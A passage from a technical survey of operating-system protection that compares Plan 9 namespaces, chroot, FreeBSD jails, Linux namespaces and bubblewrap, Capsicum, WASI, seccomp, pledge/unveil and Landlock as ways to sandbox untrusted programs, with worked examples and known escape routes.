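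The difficulty of storing capabilities on disk is also a weak explanation for the whole history. It seriously harmed CAL-TSS, but Plessey, Hydra, IBM and KeyKOS all had workable solutions. seL4 and Fuchsia avoid the problem by recreating their capabilities at startup.

Complexity explains more of the difference in how these systems fared. CAL-TSS and the Intel 432 introduced many new ideas at once, while the Plessey 250 had a few simple mechanisms and one specific purpose. Small kernels such as seL4 have removed much of this complexity from the protected core, but somebody still has to decide which capabilities each program receives. CAP's unnecessary privileges came from these decisions and could have occurred even on a perfectly designed machine.

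Existing software is probably the greatest obstacle to adopting capability systems. Most programs rely on being able to open any of their user's files by name, and a capability system can run them only if it imitates the system they were written for. The CAL-TSS team imitated the manufacturer's operating system, Scope, in about three person-months, and many Scope programs ran without changes, but they did not use the new protection. Fuchsia can similarly run Linux programs through a compatibility layer. Such a layer can restrict a group of old programs as a whole, but restricting each program separately requires someone to adapt the programs or find out what access each one needs.

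Adopting capabilities can take little work if the change is narrower, as with CHERI. *Assessing the Viability of an Open-Source CHERI Desktop Software Ecosystem* (Watson, Laurie and Richardson, 2021) reports that adapting about six million lines of C and C++ code required changing only 0.026% of them. Much of this software already used pointers in ways that CHERI allows. The software could also still open files by name, so the programmers did not have to redesign how it obtained access to them.

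Most of the capability systems that reached customers were sold where one company could choose the software. Plessey supplied the programs for its telephone exchanges, and Google controls what runs on a Nest Hub. Even the System/38, which customers programmed themselves, came with IBM's own operating system and business languages. Companies selling general-purpose PCs lack this control because their customers already own programs and expect them to work.

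## Per-process namespaces

With per-process namespaces, existing programs can still open files by name, but each process or group of processes has its own table of what the names refer to. When a program opens `/dev/cons`, the kernel looks up the name in that table. If the name is not there, the call fails, even if the user's account could open the file from another process.

Plan 9, an operating system that Bell Labs began in the late 1980s, uses per-process namespaces for almost everything. Its designers mainly wanted to let people assemble their own view of a network of computers, and security was a secondary benefit.

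### Resources as files

*Plan 9 from Bell Labs* (Pike, Presotto and colleagues, 1995) describes a system designed around three principles. Programs name and use resources like files, a single protocol called 9P provides access to them, and each process joins the file trees it needs into a private namespace.

The file `/dev/cons`, for example, stands for the keyboard and the text on the screen. Each running process has a directory such as `/proc/27`, where the file `mem` contains the process's memory and writing `kill` to the file `ctl` ends the process. To make a network connection, a program opens `/net/tcp/clone` and reads a number from it, say 4. It then writes `connect 135.104.9.52!23` to `/net/tcp/4/ctl` and exchanges data through `/net/tcp/4/data`. A program that cannot name these files has no network connection, so one table can restrict resources that Unix handles through separate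 system calls.

A file server is a program that supplies such a tree. It can be part of the kernel, an ordinary process or a program on another machine, and clients use it in the same way in each case. 9P has 17 kinds of message, and reading a file takes five of them:

1. `attach` gives the server the user's name and connects the client to the root of the tree. The client then has a reference to the root, called a fid.
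2. `walk` moves a fid down one level of the tree, so the client sends one for each part of the path.
3. `open` makes the server check whether the user from step 1 may use the file in this way.
4. `read` fetches the data.
5. `clunk` discards the fid.

The server learns who the user is only in step 1. Moody's *Namespaces as Security Domains* explains that a process changing to another user must therefore build a new namespace, because its existing connections would still carry the old user's permissions.

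### Mount, bind and union directories

A process fills its table with two system calls. `mount` attaches a file server's tree at a chosen name, and requires a file descriptor for a connection to that server. `bind` takes something already in the namespace and makes it appear under another name as well. Pike, Presotto and colleagues, in *The Use of Name Spaces in Plan 9*, give this example:

`bind("1995/0301/sys/include", "/sys/include", REPLACE)`

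Programs normally find the system's header files in `/sys/include`. After this call, only programs that share the caller's namespace find the backup copies from 1 March 1995 there instead. A third call, `unmount`, removes an entry.

`mount` and `bind` can also add a directory before or after the existing contents instead of replacing them. The result is a union directory, which the kernel searches in order until it finds a match. Plan 9 builds `/bin` this way from the programs for the machine's processor, a directory of shell scripts, and the user's own programs. A new file goes into the first directory in the union that was added with file creation allowed.

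The kernel stores the table as pairs of references, "from" and "to". Suppose Bob binds his directory `/usr/bob/report` to the name `/work`, and a program then opens `/work/ch1`. The kernel walks to `/work`, finds that it matches the "from" side of an entry, and looks up `ch1` in the directory on the "to" side, `/usr/bob/report`. It matches using numbers that identify the server and the file, so the spelling of the path does not matter.

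Plan 9's window system gives every window its own `/dev/cons`. A program can open `/dev/cons` and read its own window's keyboard input without knowing that other windows exist. Pike and colleagues compare such a name to the phrase "my house", whose meaning depends on the speaker.

### Copying, emptying and freezing the table

The system call `rfork` creates a process and determines what it shares with its parent. According to 9front's *fork(2)*, the manual page of a version of Plan 9 that volunteers maintain, these flags affect the namespace:

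| Flag | Effect |
|---|---|
| none of these | the child shares its parent's table, and each sees the other's changes |
| `RFNAMEG` | the child gets a copy of the table, and later changes are independent |
| `RFCNAMEG` | the child starts with an empty table |
| `RFNOMNT` | nobody can mount anything more in the table, and most names for kernel devices stop working |

`RFCNAMEG` resembles the 1966 design by Dennis and Van Horn, in which a new process starts with an empty capability list. The child can fill its table only by mounting a descriptor it already holds, unless it can use the special device names described below.

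### A program with one directory and a console

Suppose Bob wants to run `tidy`, a stranger's program that cleans up text, on his report. It needs the directory `/usr/bob/report` and a console for messages. 9front has a command for this, which 9front's *auth(8)* documents:

`auth/box -r /dev/cons -c /usr/bob/report /usr/bob/bin/tidy`

The source code, which Bernstein (2022), in *auth/box*, revised, shows how the command works:

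1. It copies its own namespace, so that its changes do not affect Bob's shell.
2. It creates a skeleton tree with empty placeholders for `/dev/cons`, `/usr/bob/report` and the program itself.
3. It binds each real file or directory over its placeholder.
4. It binds the new tree over the root directory, `/`.
5. It removes access to the kernel's devices and starts `tidy`.

If `tidy` now opens `/usr/bob/report/ch1`, it gets Bob's file. If it tries `/usr/bob/mail`, the kernel reports that there is no such file. `/net` does not exist either, so `tidy` cannot send the report over the network. Bob did not have to change the program or create an account for it.

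The flags restrict `tidy` less than they appear to. The `-c` flag lets it create files in the directory. With `-r` it could not create files directly there, but it could still overwrite any existing file that Bob may write to. To make the directory read-only, Bob would need a file server that refuses writes. `tidy` also inherits open file descriptors from Bob's shell. Normally these are just its connections to the console, but if the shell had left Bob's mail file open, `tidy` might be able to read it without needing its name.

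### Names that bypass the table

A process needs some names to start building its namespace from, so Plan 9's kernel recognises device names that don't depend on the namespace. Each consists of `#` and a character. `#I` refers to the network, `#p` to the processes, and `#s` to a directory where programs post connections to file servers. Programs use these names routinely. For example, the 9front command for becoming a user with almost no permissions opens `#c/user` directly (9front, *none.c*).

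These names would make step 4 of Bob's example useless by itself. `tidy` could bind `#I` to `/net` and regain network access, or find the main file server under `#s` and mount the whole file system. It might also call `unmount`. Jeandel (2024), in *Namespaces (part 1)*, bound a directory over his home directory and then recovered the original files with one `unmount` command. He suggests leaving that command out of the new namespace. This would stop a person at a keyboard, but a program can make the system call directly.

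`RFNOMNT` was Plan 9's original answer, but Moody found it "too large a hammer". After one program in a chain has used it, no later program can rearrange its own namespace. According to Plan 9's *fork(2)*, `RFNOMNT` disables every name that begins with `#`, but Moody (2022), in *fork(2): Document RFNOMNT edge cases*, corrected 9front's manual to list five devices that still work, including the process device, `#p`. Since `tidy` runs as Bob, it could use `#p` to read the memory of Bob's mail program.

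Moody therefore added a way to remove devices one at a time. For example, a process can remove `#s` and leave the rest by writing `chdev &~ s` to `/dev/drivers`. Other forms of the command keep only the listed devices or remove every device. The kernel stores one bit per device for each namespace and checks it whenever a program uses a name beginning with `#`. The code can only add prohibitions, so a program cannot restore a device it has given up. Removing the mount device, which has no ordinary name of its own, disables `mount` and `bind`.

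Existing bindings continue to work after a process gives up a device. For example, a process can bind `#I1`, one of several separate network stacks, to `/net` and then give up the network device. It keeps that stack but can no longer reach the others. Similarly, Moody's web server uses `#s` to mount a small tree containing its pages, then gives up `#s` so that it cannot find the main file system there.

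Every process with access to the `#s` device, usually named `/srv`, can see everything posted there, so programs that use it needed another change. In 9front, a process can now open `/srv/clone` to get a private board, bind it over `/srv` and give up the global one. Its children can exchange connections on the private board, which disappears when the last reference to the descriptor from `/srv/clone` closes.

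To prevent escape through `unmount`, Moody passes the assembled tree through an intermediate file server and mounts the result as the root of a new namespace, so the old root is not underneath it. `auth/box` instead binds its tree over the old root, so its protection depends on the kernel rejecting attempts to undo that binding after step 5.

Moody's work closes the gap that the device names left, though he calls it only a step towards using namespaces as security boundaries. He had not yet tried to divide the process device, so a program that needs `/proc` to inspect its own children can also see other processes. Jeandel found no way to divide the device.

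### Chroot and jails

Unix began with one file tree for everybody. The system call `chroot` changes the directory from which a process resolves paths that begin with a slash. If an administrator sets this directory to `/srv/web` for a web server, the server opens `/srv/web/etc/passwd` when it tries to open `/etc/passwd`.

Chroot restricts only file names. A server confined this way can still see other processes and use the network, because Unix has separate names for those. In 2003 Daniel Carosone complained on a NetBSD mailing list that there were "far too many namespaces", including files, sockets, shared memory and system settings. The server also keeps any descriptors it opened before it was confined, and if it runs as superuser it can usually break out.

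FreeBSD's jails, introduced in 2000, restrict processes more than chroot does (MTU LUG, 2024). A process in a jail sees only the processes in that jail and can use only the network addresses the administrator assigned to it. Even a superuser inside the jail cannot load code into the kernel or, by default, mount file systems. The jail still shares the kernel and the system clock with the rest of the machine. Moody sees jails as a tool for administrators who want several small Unix systems on one computer, and considers them too awkward for restricting a single process. With jails, Bob would have to ask an administrator each time he wanted to run a stranger's program.

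Unix has a good reason to require an administrator for binding files. Suppose Bob could bind any file over any other in a private namespace. He could put his own file at `/etc/passwd`, with a superuser password he had chosen, and start `su`. This set-UID program runs with the superuser's access and gives its caller a superuser shell if the password is right. `su` would check the password against Bob's file and accept it. This is a confused deputy attack in which Bob changes what the name `/etc/passwd` refers to.

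*Glen or Glenda* (Van Hensbergen, 2005) explains why Plan 9 can let users bind over anything. Plan 9's login and configuration services start with the machine or run on other computers, so they do not read their settings from a user's namespace. Plan 9 also has no superuser whose access a user could obtain through such a binding.

### Linux namespaces

Alexander Viro proposed Plan 9-style namespaces for Linux in 2000 and released the code in February 2001. A new mount namespace begins as a copy of the parent's, and later mounts in one do not appear in the other. Linux has no equivalent of Plan 9's `RFCNAMEG` flag, which creates an empty namespace, so a tool has to make a small namespace by constructing a new root and detaching the old one. Creating a mount namespace required CAP_SYS_ADMIN, the broadest of the superuser flags, and in 2005 Van Hensbergen complained that this requirement kept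 almost everyone from using the feature.

Since Linux does not represent everything as files, its developers had to add a separate type of namespace for each kind of name. *Sandbox mechanics*, a set of lecture slides from UT Austin, lists seven types, and Linux gained an eighth in 2020 for clocks that count from startup. The slides show a shell running in new process and network namespaces. The shell has process number 1, and a list of processes includes none from outside the namespace. Trying to kill the host's process 4242 fails with "No such process". The only network interface is an unconnected loopback interface, which is used for traffic from the machine to itself.

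User namespaces removed the need for an administrator. According to the Linux man-pages' *user_namespaces(7)* (2026), a process can have user ID 0 inside such a namespace and an ordinary ID outside, and any user has been able to create one since Linux 3.8 (2013). Inside it, Bob has enough privilege to create the other types of namespace. The `su` attack fails because the kernel ignores a program's set-UID bit if the file's owner has no counterpart in the namespace. Bob can still put his own file at `/etc/passwd`, but the `su` that reads it has no more access than he does.

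| Mechanism | Who can set it up | What becomes private | What stays shared, for example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan 9 namespace | any user | names of files, devices, connections and processes | processor time, memory, any `#` devices still allowed |
| chroot | superuser | the directory where paths start | network, processes, user IDs |
| FreeBSD jail | superuser | file tree, visible processes, network addresses | kernel, system clock |
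| Linux mount namespace | holder of CAP_SYS_ADMIN | mounted file systems | network, processes, user IDs |
| Linux process namespace | holder of CAP_SYS_ADMIN | process numbers | files, network |
| Linux network namespace | holder of CAP_SYS_ADMIN | network interfaces, addresses, ports | files, processes |
| Linux user namespace | any user | user IDs, superuser flags | kernel, calendar time |

An ordinary user can set up a mount, process or network namespace by creating a user namespace first. This also makes `chroot` available (alerighi, 2024, *Linux sandboxing with namespaces*). Some operations, such as setting the calendar time, loading a kernel module and creating a device, still need real superuser privilege because no namespace covers the resource (Linux man-pages).

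All these processes also use the same kernel, so a bug in it can let a program escape from every namespace at once. User namespaces make this somewhat worse because they let any user run parts of the kernel, such as the code for mounting file systems, that only a superuser could reach before. Ubuntu has restricted them by default since version 24.04 for this reason. Namespaces also do not limit how much memory or processor time a program uses. Linux uses a separate mechanism, control groups, for that.

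### Assembling a sandbox with bubblewrap

Bubblewrap is a command-line tool that combines these namespaces. Flatpak, a system for distributing Linux desktop applications, uses it to run each application in a sandbox. Bob could run a Linux version of `tidy` like this:

`bwrap --unshare-all --ro-bind /usr /usr --symlink usr/lib /lib --symlink usr/lib64 /lib64 --bind ~/report /report --chdir /report /usr/bin/tidy`

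The first option creates new user, process and network namespaces, among others, so `tidy` has no network connection. Bubblewrap always creates a mount namespace and starts it with an empty root directory, so `tidy` can name only what the remaining options add. It can write to Bob's report and read the programs and libraries in `/usr`, but it cannot name his mail or his other documents.

Plan 9's version of the example needed nothing like `/usr`. Linux programs usually load shared libraries when they start, and many also expect configuration files, fonts or a list of time zones. Bob can use trial and error to find out what a program needs, but he may be tempted to bind in his whole home directory when something fails.

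`tidy` inherits descriptors for Bob's terminal, and on many Linux systems a program with such a descriptor can insert characters into the terminal's input. It could insert a command and exit, and Bob's shell would then run the command with all his access. A smaller mount namespace would not stop this attack, because it needs no file name. Bubblewrap's `--new-session` option prevents it by detaching the program from the terminal, and newer kernels can disable this way of inserting characters.

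### Two writable files in one namespace

A namespace limits what a program can name. The program still passes a name to `open()`, and the kernel or file server still checks the user's permissions. Suppose Bob runs a program that converts documents for his colleagues. Its namespace contains two writable files, `/work/result` for the converted text and `/work/usage` for a record of who used the program. A colleague who sends a document can choose the name of the output file.

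Alice asks the program to write her output to `/work/usage`. The name exists in the namespace and the program runs as Bob, who may write to the file, so the call succeeds and the output replaces the usage record. The namespace protects Bob's mail and everything else outside it, but it cannot protect this file because the program needs it. As with Tymshare's compiler, the request to open the file does not specify whether to use Alice's access or Bob's.

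A per-process namespace can keep a program from opening the wrong file if that file is outside the namespace. MIT CSAIL's course notes *Capabilities and other protection mechanisms* describe a project directory that Alice and Bob share. Alice tells her mail program to send a file from the directory, but Bob has replaced it with a symbolic link to one of her private files. The program follows the link using Alice's permissions and sends the private file. If the program's namespace contained only the project directory, the link would point to a name that did not exist there. Bob could still substitute another file from the same directory.

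Bob can fix his converter and still use names. The program could always write its output to the fixed name `/out`, and whoever starts it for Alice could bind her file to that name. Alice must supply the file as an open descriptor or bind it herself. If she sends a name and Bob's starting program looks it up with Bob's access, the starting program has the same problem the converter had. Once the file is bound correctly, `/out` works like an index in a capability list. The program uses it to select a resource that somebody with access has already chosen.

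A namespace therefore does the work of a capability list under these conditions:

- The program can reach resources only through its table and the descriptors it was meant to have.
- It cannot add an entry for something it does not already hold.
- It uses each name for one purpose and never looks up a name from someone it serves.
- The user's permissions allow what the binding was meant to allow, and no more.

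An entry in a capability list includes the right to read or write, but a name in a namespace can refer to a file that the user isn't allowed to open, or to one that the user can change but the program should only read. Plan 9 often restricts both the namespace and the user. Its guest file-transfer service runs in a small namespace, and the user `none`, which anyone can become without a password, can read only files that are open to everybody.

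### Passing access between namespaces

Names also behave differently from capabilities when one program sends them to another. If the converter tells a printing program to print `/work/result`, the printing program looks the name up in its own table and may find a different file or none. Sending a capability instead would give the printing program access to exactly the file the converter meant.

Of the four ways to obtain a capability, namespaces support endowment best, since a parent can prepare its child's namespace before the child starts. Introduction is harder because, as Pike and colleagues acknowledged in 1995, a Plan 9 process could not give another process a description of its namespace except by inheritance. Two running programs can still exchange access by posting connections in a shared `/srv` or by sharing a namespace, but then every process that uses the same `/srv` or namespace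 may get that access too.

A file server can also restrict what lies behind a name, much like the forwarders that make capabilities revocable. Plan 9's `iostats` command runs a program in a private namespace and intercepts its file requests to count them. A similar server could refuse some requests, or stop answering when Bob wants to withdraw access. Dan C. (2018), who noticed the correspondence between namespaces and capabilities while working on the research system Akaros, proposed this for networks. A process would see an ordinary `/net`, but the server behind it would allow connections only to certain machines and ports. He considered this finer-grained control than granting a process a general right to make connections.

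A name can also give a program much more authority than Bob expects. The slides from UT Austin recommend treating every file, directory and socket in a sandbox as a capability. One of their examples is the control socket of Docker, a program that manages containers. If Bob binds this socket into the namespace, he adds only one name, but the program inside can use it to make Docker start a new process with access to the whole machine.

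### Unmodified programs

The main practical advantage of namespaces over capabilities is that they work with programs written without either in mind. In a namespace that contains `cp`, its libraries and two files, the command `cp foo.txt bar.txt` works as usual but has access to little else. If Bob binds in whole directories instead, `cp` can still copy one into another, which `cat` could not do with its two descriptors.

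A namespace can replace a resource as well as remove one. On a Plan 9 machine without an internet connection, the command `import helix /net` makes the network files of another machine, Helix, appear in the local `/net`. An unmodified `telnet` program then connects through Helix. The same technique could give an untrusted program a false home directory or a network with nothing on it.

The program has to work with the namespace it is given, though. A program that must write to `/var/log` will fail if that directory is missing, and one meant to open any document the user picks can open only those that somebody put in its namespace beforehand. Separate namespaces can also confuse users. If Bob mounts a USB stick in one Plan 9 window, it does not appear in the others, and Van Hensbergen thought such differences would be quite a departure from what Linux users expected.

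## Capabilities in Unix and WebAssembly

A per-process namespace gives a program a smaller table of names. Capsicum, which Watson and colleagues added to FreeBSD, stops a sandboxed program from using global names at all. The program is limited to file descriptors that it already holds, derives from those, or receives from other programs. WASI, a system interface for WebAssembly programs, uses a similar design. Filters and rule sets such as seccomp, pledge and Landlock leave the names in place and forbid some of their uses.

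### Capability mode

A program that uses Capsicum starts with all its user's access, opens what it needs and then calls `cap_enter()`. This sets a flag on the process that no later call can clear. Any process it creates inherits the flag. The kernel then stops the process from reaching new resources through global names, which any process on the machine can use. Watson and colleagues list eleven kinds:

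| Global names | What they refer to |
|---|---|
| Process IDs | running processes |
| File paths | files |
| NFS file handles | files on a network file server |
| File system IDs | mounted file systems |
| Protocol addresses | network endpoints and local sockets |
| `sysctl` names | system settings and information |
| System V IPC numbers | shared memory, semaphores and message queues |
| POSIX IPC names | the same kinds of object in a newer interface |
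| System clocks | clocks and timers |
| Jail identifiers | FreeBSD jails |
| CPU sets | rules about which processors a program may use |

Capability mode also blocks calls that restart the machine or load code into the kernel. It allows limited use of some other calls. For example, a process can create unnamed shared memory and use about 30 of the 3,000 `sysctl` parameters.

Watson and colleagues put many of the checks deep in the kernel instead of where system calls arrive. Every path lookup goes through one function, so one check there covers them all. This includes the lookup caused by `fexecve`, which starts a program from a file descriptor rather than a path. The program file normally contains the path of a linker, which loads the program's libraries, and without the check the kernel would open that path.

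### Rights on file descriptors

Ordinary Unix descriptors carry extra authority. For example, a program can call `fchmod` on a file it opened read-only. Capsicum removes this authority by attaching a set of rights to each descriptor, chosen from about 60. `pread` needs only the right to read, because the program specifies the position to read from. `read` also needs the right to seek, because it moves the file's current position. Watson and colleagues wanted a level of detail between that of a pure message-passing system, which needs only the rights to send and receive, and that of mandatory access control, which can involve hundreds of checks.

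The kernel checks a descriptor's rights each time it converts the descriptor number into a reference to the open file. A process can reduce these rights but cannot add to them. In 2010, a process reduced them by calling `cap_new`, which made a second descriptor with fewer rights. By 2017 the call was `cap_rights_limit`, according to *A comparison of Unix sandboxing techniques* by Anderson, one of Capsicum's designers.

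### Directories and the ".." problem

When the files a program will need aren't known in advance, it can hold a descriptor for a directory and open files there with `openat`, which takes a descriptor and a path. If descriptor 4 refers to `/lib`, then `openat(4, "libc.so.7")` succeeds, but `openat(4, "/etc/passwd")` and `openat(4, "../etc/passwd")` fail. Files opened this way get their rights from the directory's descriptor, so Bob could give the text-cleaning program `tidy` read-only access to his report directory. On Plan 9, this would have required a file server that refused writes.

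The 2010 design rejects any path containing "..", even one like `drafts/../ch1` that ends inside the directory. It might seem enough to reject ".." only when the lookup has reached the top directory. That works if a program has a single directory, but not if it has two and can move things between them. Suppose a program holds descriptors for `/home/bob/in` and `/home/bob/out`, and wants to read `/home/bob/mail`:

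1. It asks to open `x/../../mail`, starting from `in`. The kernel enters the subdirectory `x`.
2. Before the kernel continues, another thread of the program moves `x` from `in` to `out`.
3. The kernel follows the first ".." and arrives in `out`. This is not the starting directory, so the check does not stop the lookup.
4. The second ".." leads to `/home/bob`, where the kernel finds `mail`.

Two sandboxed programs could do the same by working together. Watson and colleagues considered preventing such moves or adding more locks, but thought both were riskier than a complete ban. A related flaw turned up in FreeBSD's jails in February 2026. *Jail chroot escape via fd exchange with a different jail* (2026) describes processes in two jails that exchange directory descriptors through a shared directory.

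### Converting tcpdump and gzip

`tcpdump` prints the packets that pass through a network connection. The code that interprets them has a long history of security bugs, which anyone who can send packets to the machine can try to exploit. The program opens the network device and then enters a loop that reads and prints packets. Watson and colleagues added a call to `cap_enter()` just before the loop and a second line to report an error if the call failed.

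The two lines blocked access to the file system and new network connections, but `tcpdump` still had full use of the user's terminal, including the ability to read keystrokes. Six more lines restricted the terminal descriptors so that the program could write output but not read keystrokes.

The conversion also broke name lookup. `tcpdump` can show the names of computers instead of their numerical addresses, but the library it uses for this doesn't read its configuration file, `/etc/resolv.conf`, until the first lookup. By then the program was in capability mode, so it couldn't open the file or contact a name server. Watson and colleagues found the cause by tracing system calls and switched to a library that sends lookups to a separate program on the same machine. A programmer could easily miss a problem like this, because `tcpdump`'s own code doesn't show that the library will open a file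 later.

Converting `gzip` took more work because it opens files as it runs. Watson and colleagues kept the code that opens files in the unsandboxed main program and moved three compression and decompression functions into a separate, sandboxed process. For each file, the main program sends this process one descriptor for the input and one for the output. A malicious compressed file that took over the process could damage the output but not open anything else.

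This added 409 lines, about 16% of `gzip`'s source code, mostly to pass requests and results between the two processes. It also added about 2.4 milliseconds to each run, regardless of file size. For files of around 512 kilobytes, the two versions were within 5% of each other in speed. At first the sandboxed version was faster, because its developers had forgotten to pass on the compression level and it was using the wrong algorithm. The compiler did not detect the mistake because both processes had a valid variable for the level.

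Capsicum itself adds little overhead to a program that is already running. Entering capability mode took 1.2 microseconds, and using a restricted descriptor added about 0.06 microseconds to a system call. Most of `gzip`'s extra time went into starting a second process.

### Sandboxing Chromium

Watson and colleagues also added Capsicum to the web browser Chromium and compared it with five other mechanisms that Chromium used to restrict the processes that display web pages.

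| System | Mechanism | Lines of code | Gaps that Watson and colleagues found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windows | access control lists | 22,350 | network connections and many USB sticks unprotected |
| Linux | chroot | 605 | network and some shared memory unprotected |
| Mac OS X | Seatbelt, a set of rules about paths and other resources | 560 | very broad rights |
| Linux | SELinux, a mandatory access control system | 200 | all sandboxes share one set of broad rights |
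| Linux | seccomp | 11,301 | a helper lets the sandbox read any file |
| FreeBSD | Capsicum | 100 | none reported |

The counts measure the code needed to connect each mechanism to a browser already divided into processes. Most of the Windows code forwards forbidden system calls to a trusted process, which checks them and carries them out. Capsicum needs much less forwarding code because a sandboxed process can use its descriptors directly.

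Watson and colleagues acknowledge that they could sandbox Chromium in 100 lines only because it already had separate processes, code for sending messages between them, and a way to pass fonts as descriptors. They also reused shared-memory code from the Mac version. The line count therefore doesn't measure the work of sandboxing a browser from scratch. `gzip` is a better guide to the work of dividing a program, though it is far simpler than Chromium.

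The counts also don't measure protection. The SELinux policy needed only twice as many lines as Capsicum, but it let every sandbox read all the files in `/etc`. Deciding what to count is also hard. Anderson later wrote that the SELinux policy in this comparison "involved thousands of lines of policy", not 200. Capsicum's designers chose the comparison and judged the gaps, so "none reported" is weaker evidence than the same finding from an outside review would have been.

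### Requests made after cap_enter

Some programs need resources that are not known in advance and are not all in one directory. *Sandbox Your Program Using FreeBSD's Capsicum* (Freeland, 2025) recommends Casper, a set of helper processes that stay outside the sandbox. Before calling `cap_enter()`, a program opens a connection to a Casper service, such as the one for networking. It can later use the service to look up a name or connect a socket.

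A Casper connection can give a program more access than it needs, because the networking service normally performs any of its operations for any address. Programs can limit the connection, for instance to allow only lookups of `freebsd.org` on port 80. In May 2026 FreeBSD fixed a mistake in how the service applied these limits. FreeBSD's *Incorrect libcap_net limitation list manipulation* (2026) reports that if a program had restricted some kind of operation and then sent new limits that omitted it, the service treated the omission as permission for everything. A compromised program could use this to widen its access.

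A helper that accepts names can also become a confused deputy. Freeland's example is a program that passes messages between ordinary processes and a device. The program sometimes writes the reply to a shared memory region whose path the client supplies, and Freeland would use a Casper service to open that region. If the service can open regions belonging to several clients, one client could give the path of another's region. As with Tymshare's compiler, it would be safer for the client to send a reference instead of a name.

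Capsicum's developers also have to find and close every route to ambient authority, because FreeBSD was not designed as a capability system. In 2026 they found one they had missed in `sigqueue`, which sends a signal to a process identified by its process ID. A program in capability mode should be able to signal only itself, but FreeBSD's *sigqueue(2) missing capability mode restriction* (2026) reports that the check had been missing since 2011. The flaw affected every supported version of FreeBSD. A compromised program could have stopped or killed any other process of the same user, or any process at all if it ran as superuser. Maste's *get/setpriority* (2026) added similar checks to the calls that read and change process priorities.

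These flaws did not let a sandboxed program open files, and the fixes were small. But the flaws show a disadvantage of adding capabilities to Unix. A programmer who adds a new operation to FreeBSD has to remember to account for capability mode, whereas in a system where every operation needs a reference, the programmer has to decide which reference the new operation takes.

### WebAssembly and WASI

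WebAssembly is a portable format for compiled programs. Developers can compile C, Rust and many other languages to it, and a program called a runtime executes the result in a browser, on a server or inside another application. A WebAssembly module has its own memory and no instruction for making a system call. To affect anything outside, it has to call a function that its host, the program running it, has supplied.

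The WebAssembly System Interface, or WASI, standardises these functions for files, networking, clocks and other resources. WASI's *Introduction* describes a capability-based sandbox in which a module starts with no ambient authority and can do only what the host grants. If Bob had a WebAssembly version of `tidy`, it could work on his report like this:

1. The host opens Bob's report directory and adds it to the module's table of open directories before `tidy` starts. WASI calls this a preopened directory.
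2. `tidy` asks to open `ch1` and specifies the directory by its number in the table.
3. The runtime checks that the path stays within the directory, opens the file and returns a reference to it.

No directory in `tidy`'s table contains Bob's mail, so `tidy` cannot name it. If the host supplies no networking functions, `tidy` cannot send the report anywhere either.

WASI suits an untrusted program better than a voluntary call to `cap_enter()` does, because the host always decides what access the module gets. A FreeBSD program has all its user's access until it calls `cap_enter()`, and a malicious program would not make that call. `cap_enter()` mainly protects the user of a non-malicious program from someone who exploits a bug in it after the call. To restrict an untrusted program on FreeBSD, a user needs another program to start it in capability mode.

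Bob then has to trust the host runtime. It normally runs as an ordinary process with all his permissions, so a bug in its path check could expose his other files.

A WASI version of the C library lets Unix programs keep opening files by name. It does this by finding the preopened directory that matches each path. This makes old programs easier to adapt, but it can bring back the confused deputy problem unless the programmer explicitly chooses the directory and looks up file names supplied by a client only there.

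WASI 0.2, released in January 2024, introduced components, which are modules with precisely defined interfaces. A component can use another component's version of an interface instead of the host's (WASI calls this virtualizability). Bob could put a component that refuses writes between `tidy` and the real file system without changing `tidy`. This component would work like the forwarders that make capabilities revocable.

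WASI 0.3.0, released on 11 June 2026, lets components exchange data without waiting for each operation to finish. WASI's *Releases* lists 0.3 as the current version, but most tools still produced components for 0.2, and many programs in production used 0.1. According to *PEP 816*, Python's developers decided to go straight to 0.3 because they lacked time for 0.2. WASI has no version 1.0, and the groups responsible have not yet defined the last two stages of standardisation. WASI's proposal for threads is still at an early stage, which makes some existing programs hard to adapt.

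### System call filters

A filter blocks some requests from a process that otherwise has all its user's access. In the late 1990s and early 2000s, several tools did this by intercepting system calls and comparing file names with a list. Anderson describes two ways a program could get around them. It could submit an allowed name and change the text in memory after the check but before the kernel used it, or it could keep the same name and change the file it led to, for example by replacing a symbolic link. Copying the name to a safe place before checking it prevents only the first attack. Capsicum prevents both by checking the path during the lookup.

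Linux's seccomp was originally much stricter. From 2005, a process could enter a mode in which it could only read and write files that were already open, return from a signal handler, and exit. As in Capsicum, the process had almost nothing except its descriptors, but few programs could do useful work that way. Chromium's developers wrote more than a thousand lines of assembly code to forward other system calls to a trusted part of the program.

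Later versions let a program install its own filter, a small program that the kernel runs on every system call. The filter receives the call's number and arguments. For a file name, the argument is only the address of the text in memory, so the filter cannot check which file is being opened. It can block or allow opening files in general, but a rule about one directory needs another mechanism. Filters are also easy to get wrong. Anderson gives an example that blocks `open` but allows `openat`, which can open the same files.

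A seccomp filter is still useful for reducing the kernel code that a program can reach. If a rarely used system call has a bug that would let a program take over the kernel, a filter that blocks the call prevents the attack. Capsicum restricts what a call can access but leaves many calls available.

### Pledge and unveil

OpenBSD's `pledge`, which appeared in version 5.9 in 2016, is much simpler to use. It sorts system calls into groups, and a program lists the groups it still needs, often in one line of code. For example, `stdio` covers basic input and output, and `rpath` covers reading from the file system.

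The groups are broad, however. A program that needs to write one private file needs `wpath`, which lets it write to every file its user may write to. Freeland calls such groups "privilege silos", because a program that needs one privilege has to take the others in its group. Anderson also objected in 2017 that if a process was allowed to start other programs, its restrictions ended when it started one. OpenBSD has since added a second argument to `pledge` that restricts the newly started program.

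OpenBSD added `unveil` in 2018 to restrict which paths a process can access. The first call hides the whole file system except for the path it specifies, and later calls can add more paths. Each path has its own permissions for reading, writing, executing and creating files. A final call locks the list. The program then opens files by their usual names, and attempts to open anything outside the list fail. The result is similar to a small namespace, but `unveil` only hides what the process could already reach and does not give it a reference to anything.

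### Landlock

Landlock lets an ordinary Linux program restrict itself without an administrator's help. Salaün (2026), in *Landlock*, describes its purpose as restricting "ambient rights". To limit `tidy` to Bob's report, a program would take these steps:

1. It creates a rule set and lists the kinds of action the rules will control, such as reading, writing and creating files. Landlock denies these everywhere unless a rule allows them, but it does not restrict actions missing from the list.
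2. It opens the report directory and passes the descriptor to Landlock with the actions to allow there.
3. It applies the rule set to itself, which it cannot undo, and starts `tidy`.

`tidy` inherits the restrictions and can open its files by name as usual. The rule applies to the directory itself, not its path, so replacing a symbolic link does not bypass it. `tidy` can add more layers of rules, up to 16 in total, and an action must satisfy every layer and the user's ordinary permissions.

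The descriptor in step 2 identifies the directory for the Landlock rule, but `tidy` does not use it as a capability. If another program later sent `tidy` a descriptor for a directory outside the rules, `tidy` could not use it to open the files inside, because Landlock would check each attempt against the rules. However, a parent can still give `tidy` a particular file as a descriptor, because Landlock's file rules do not apply to files opened before the restriction.

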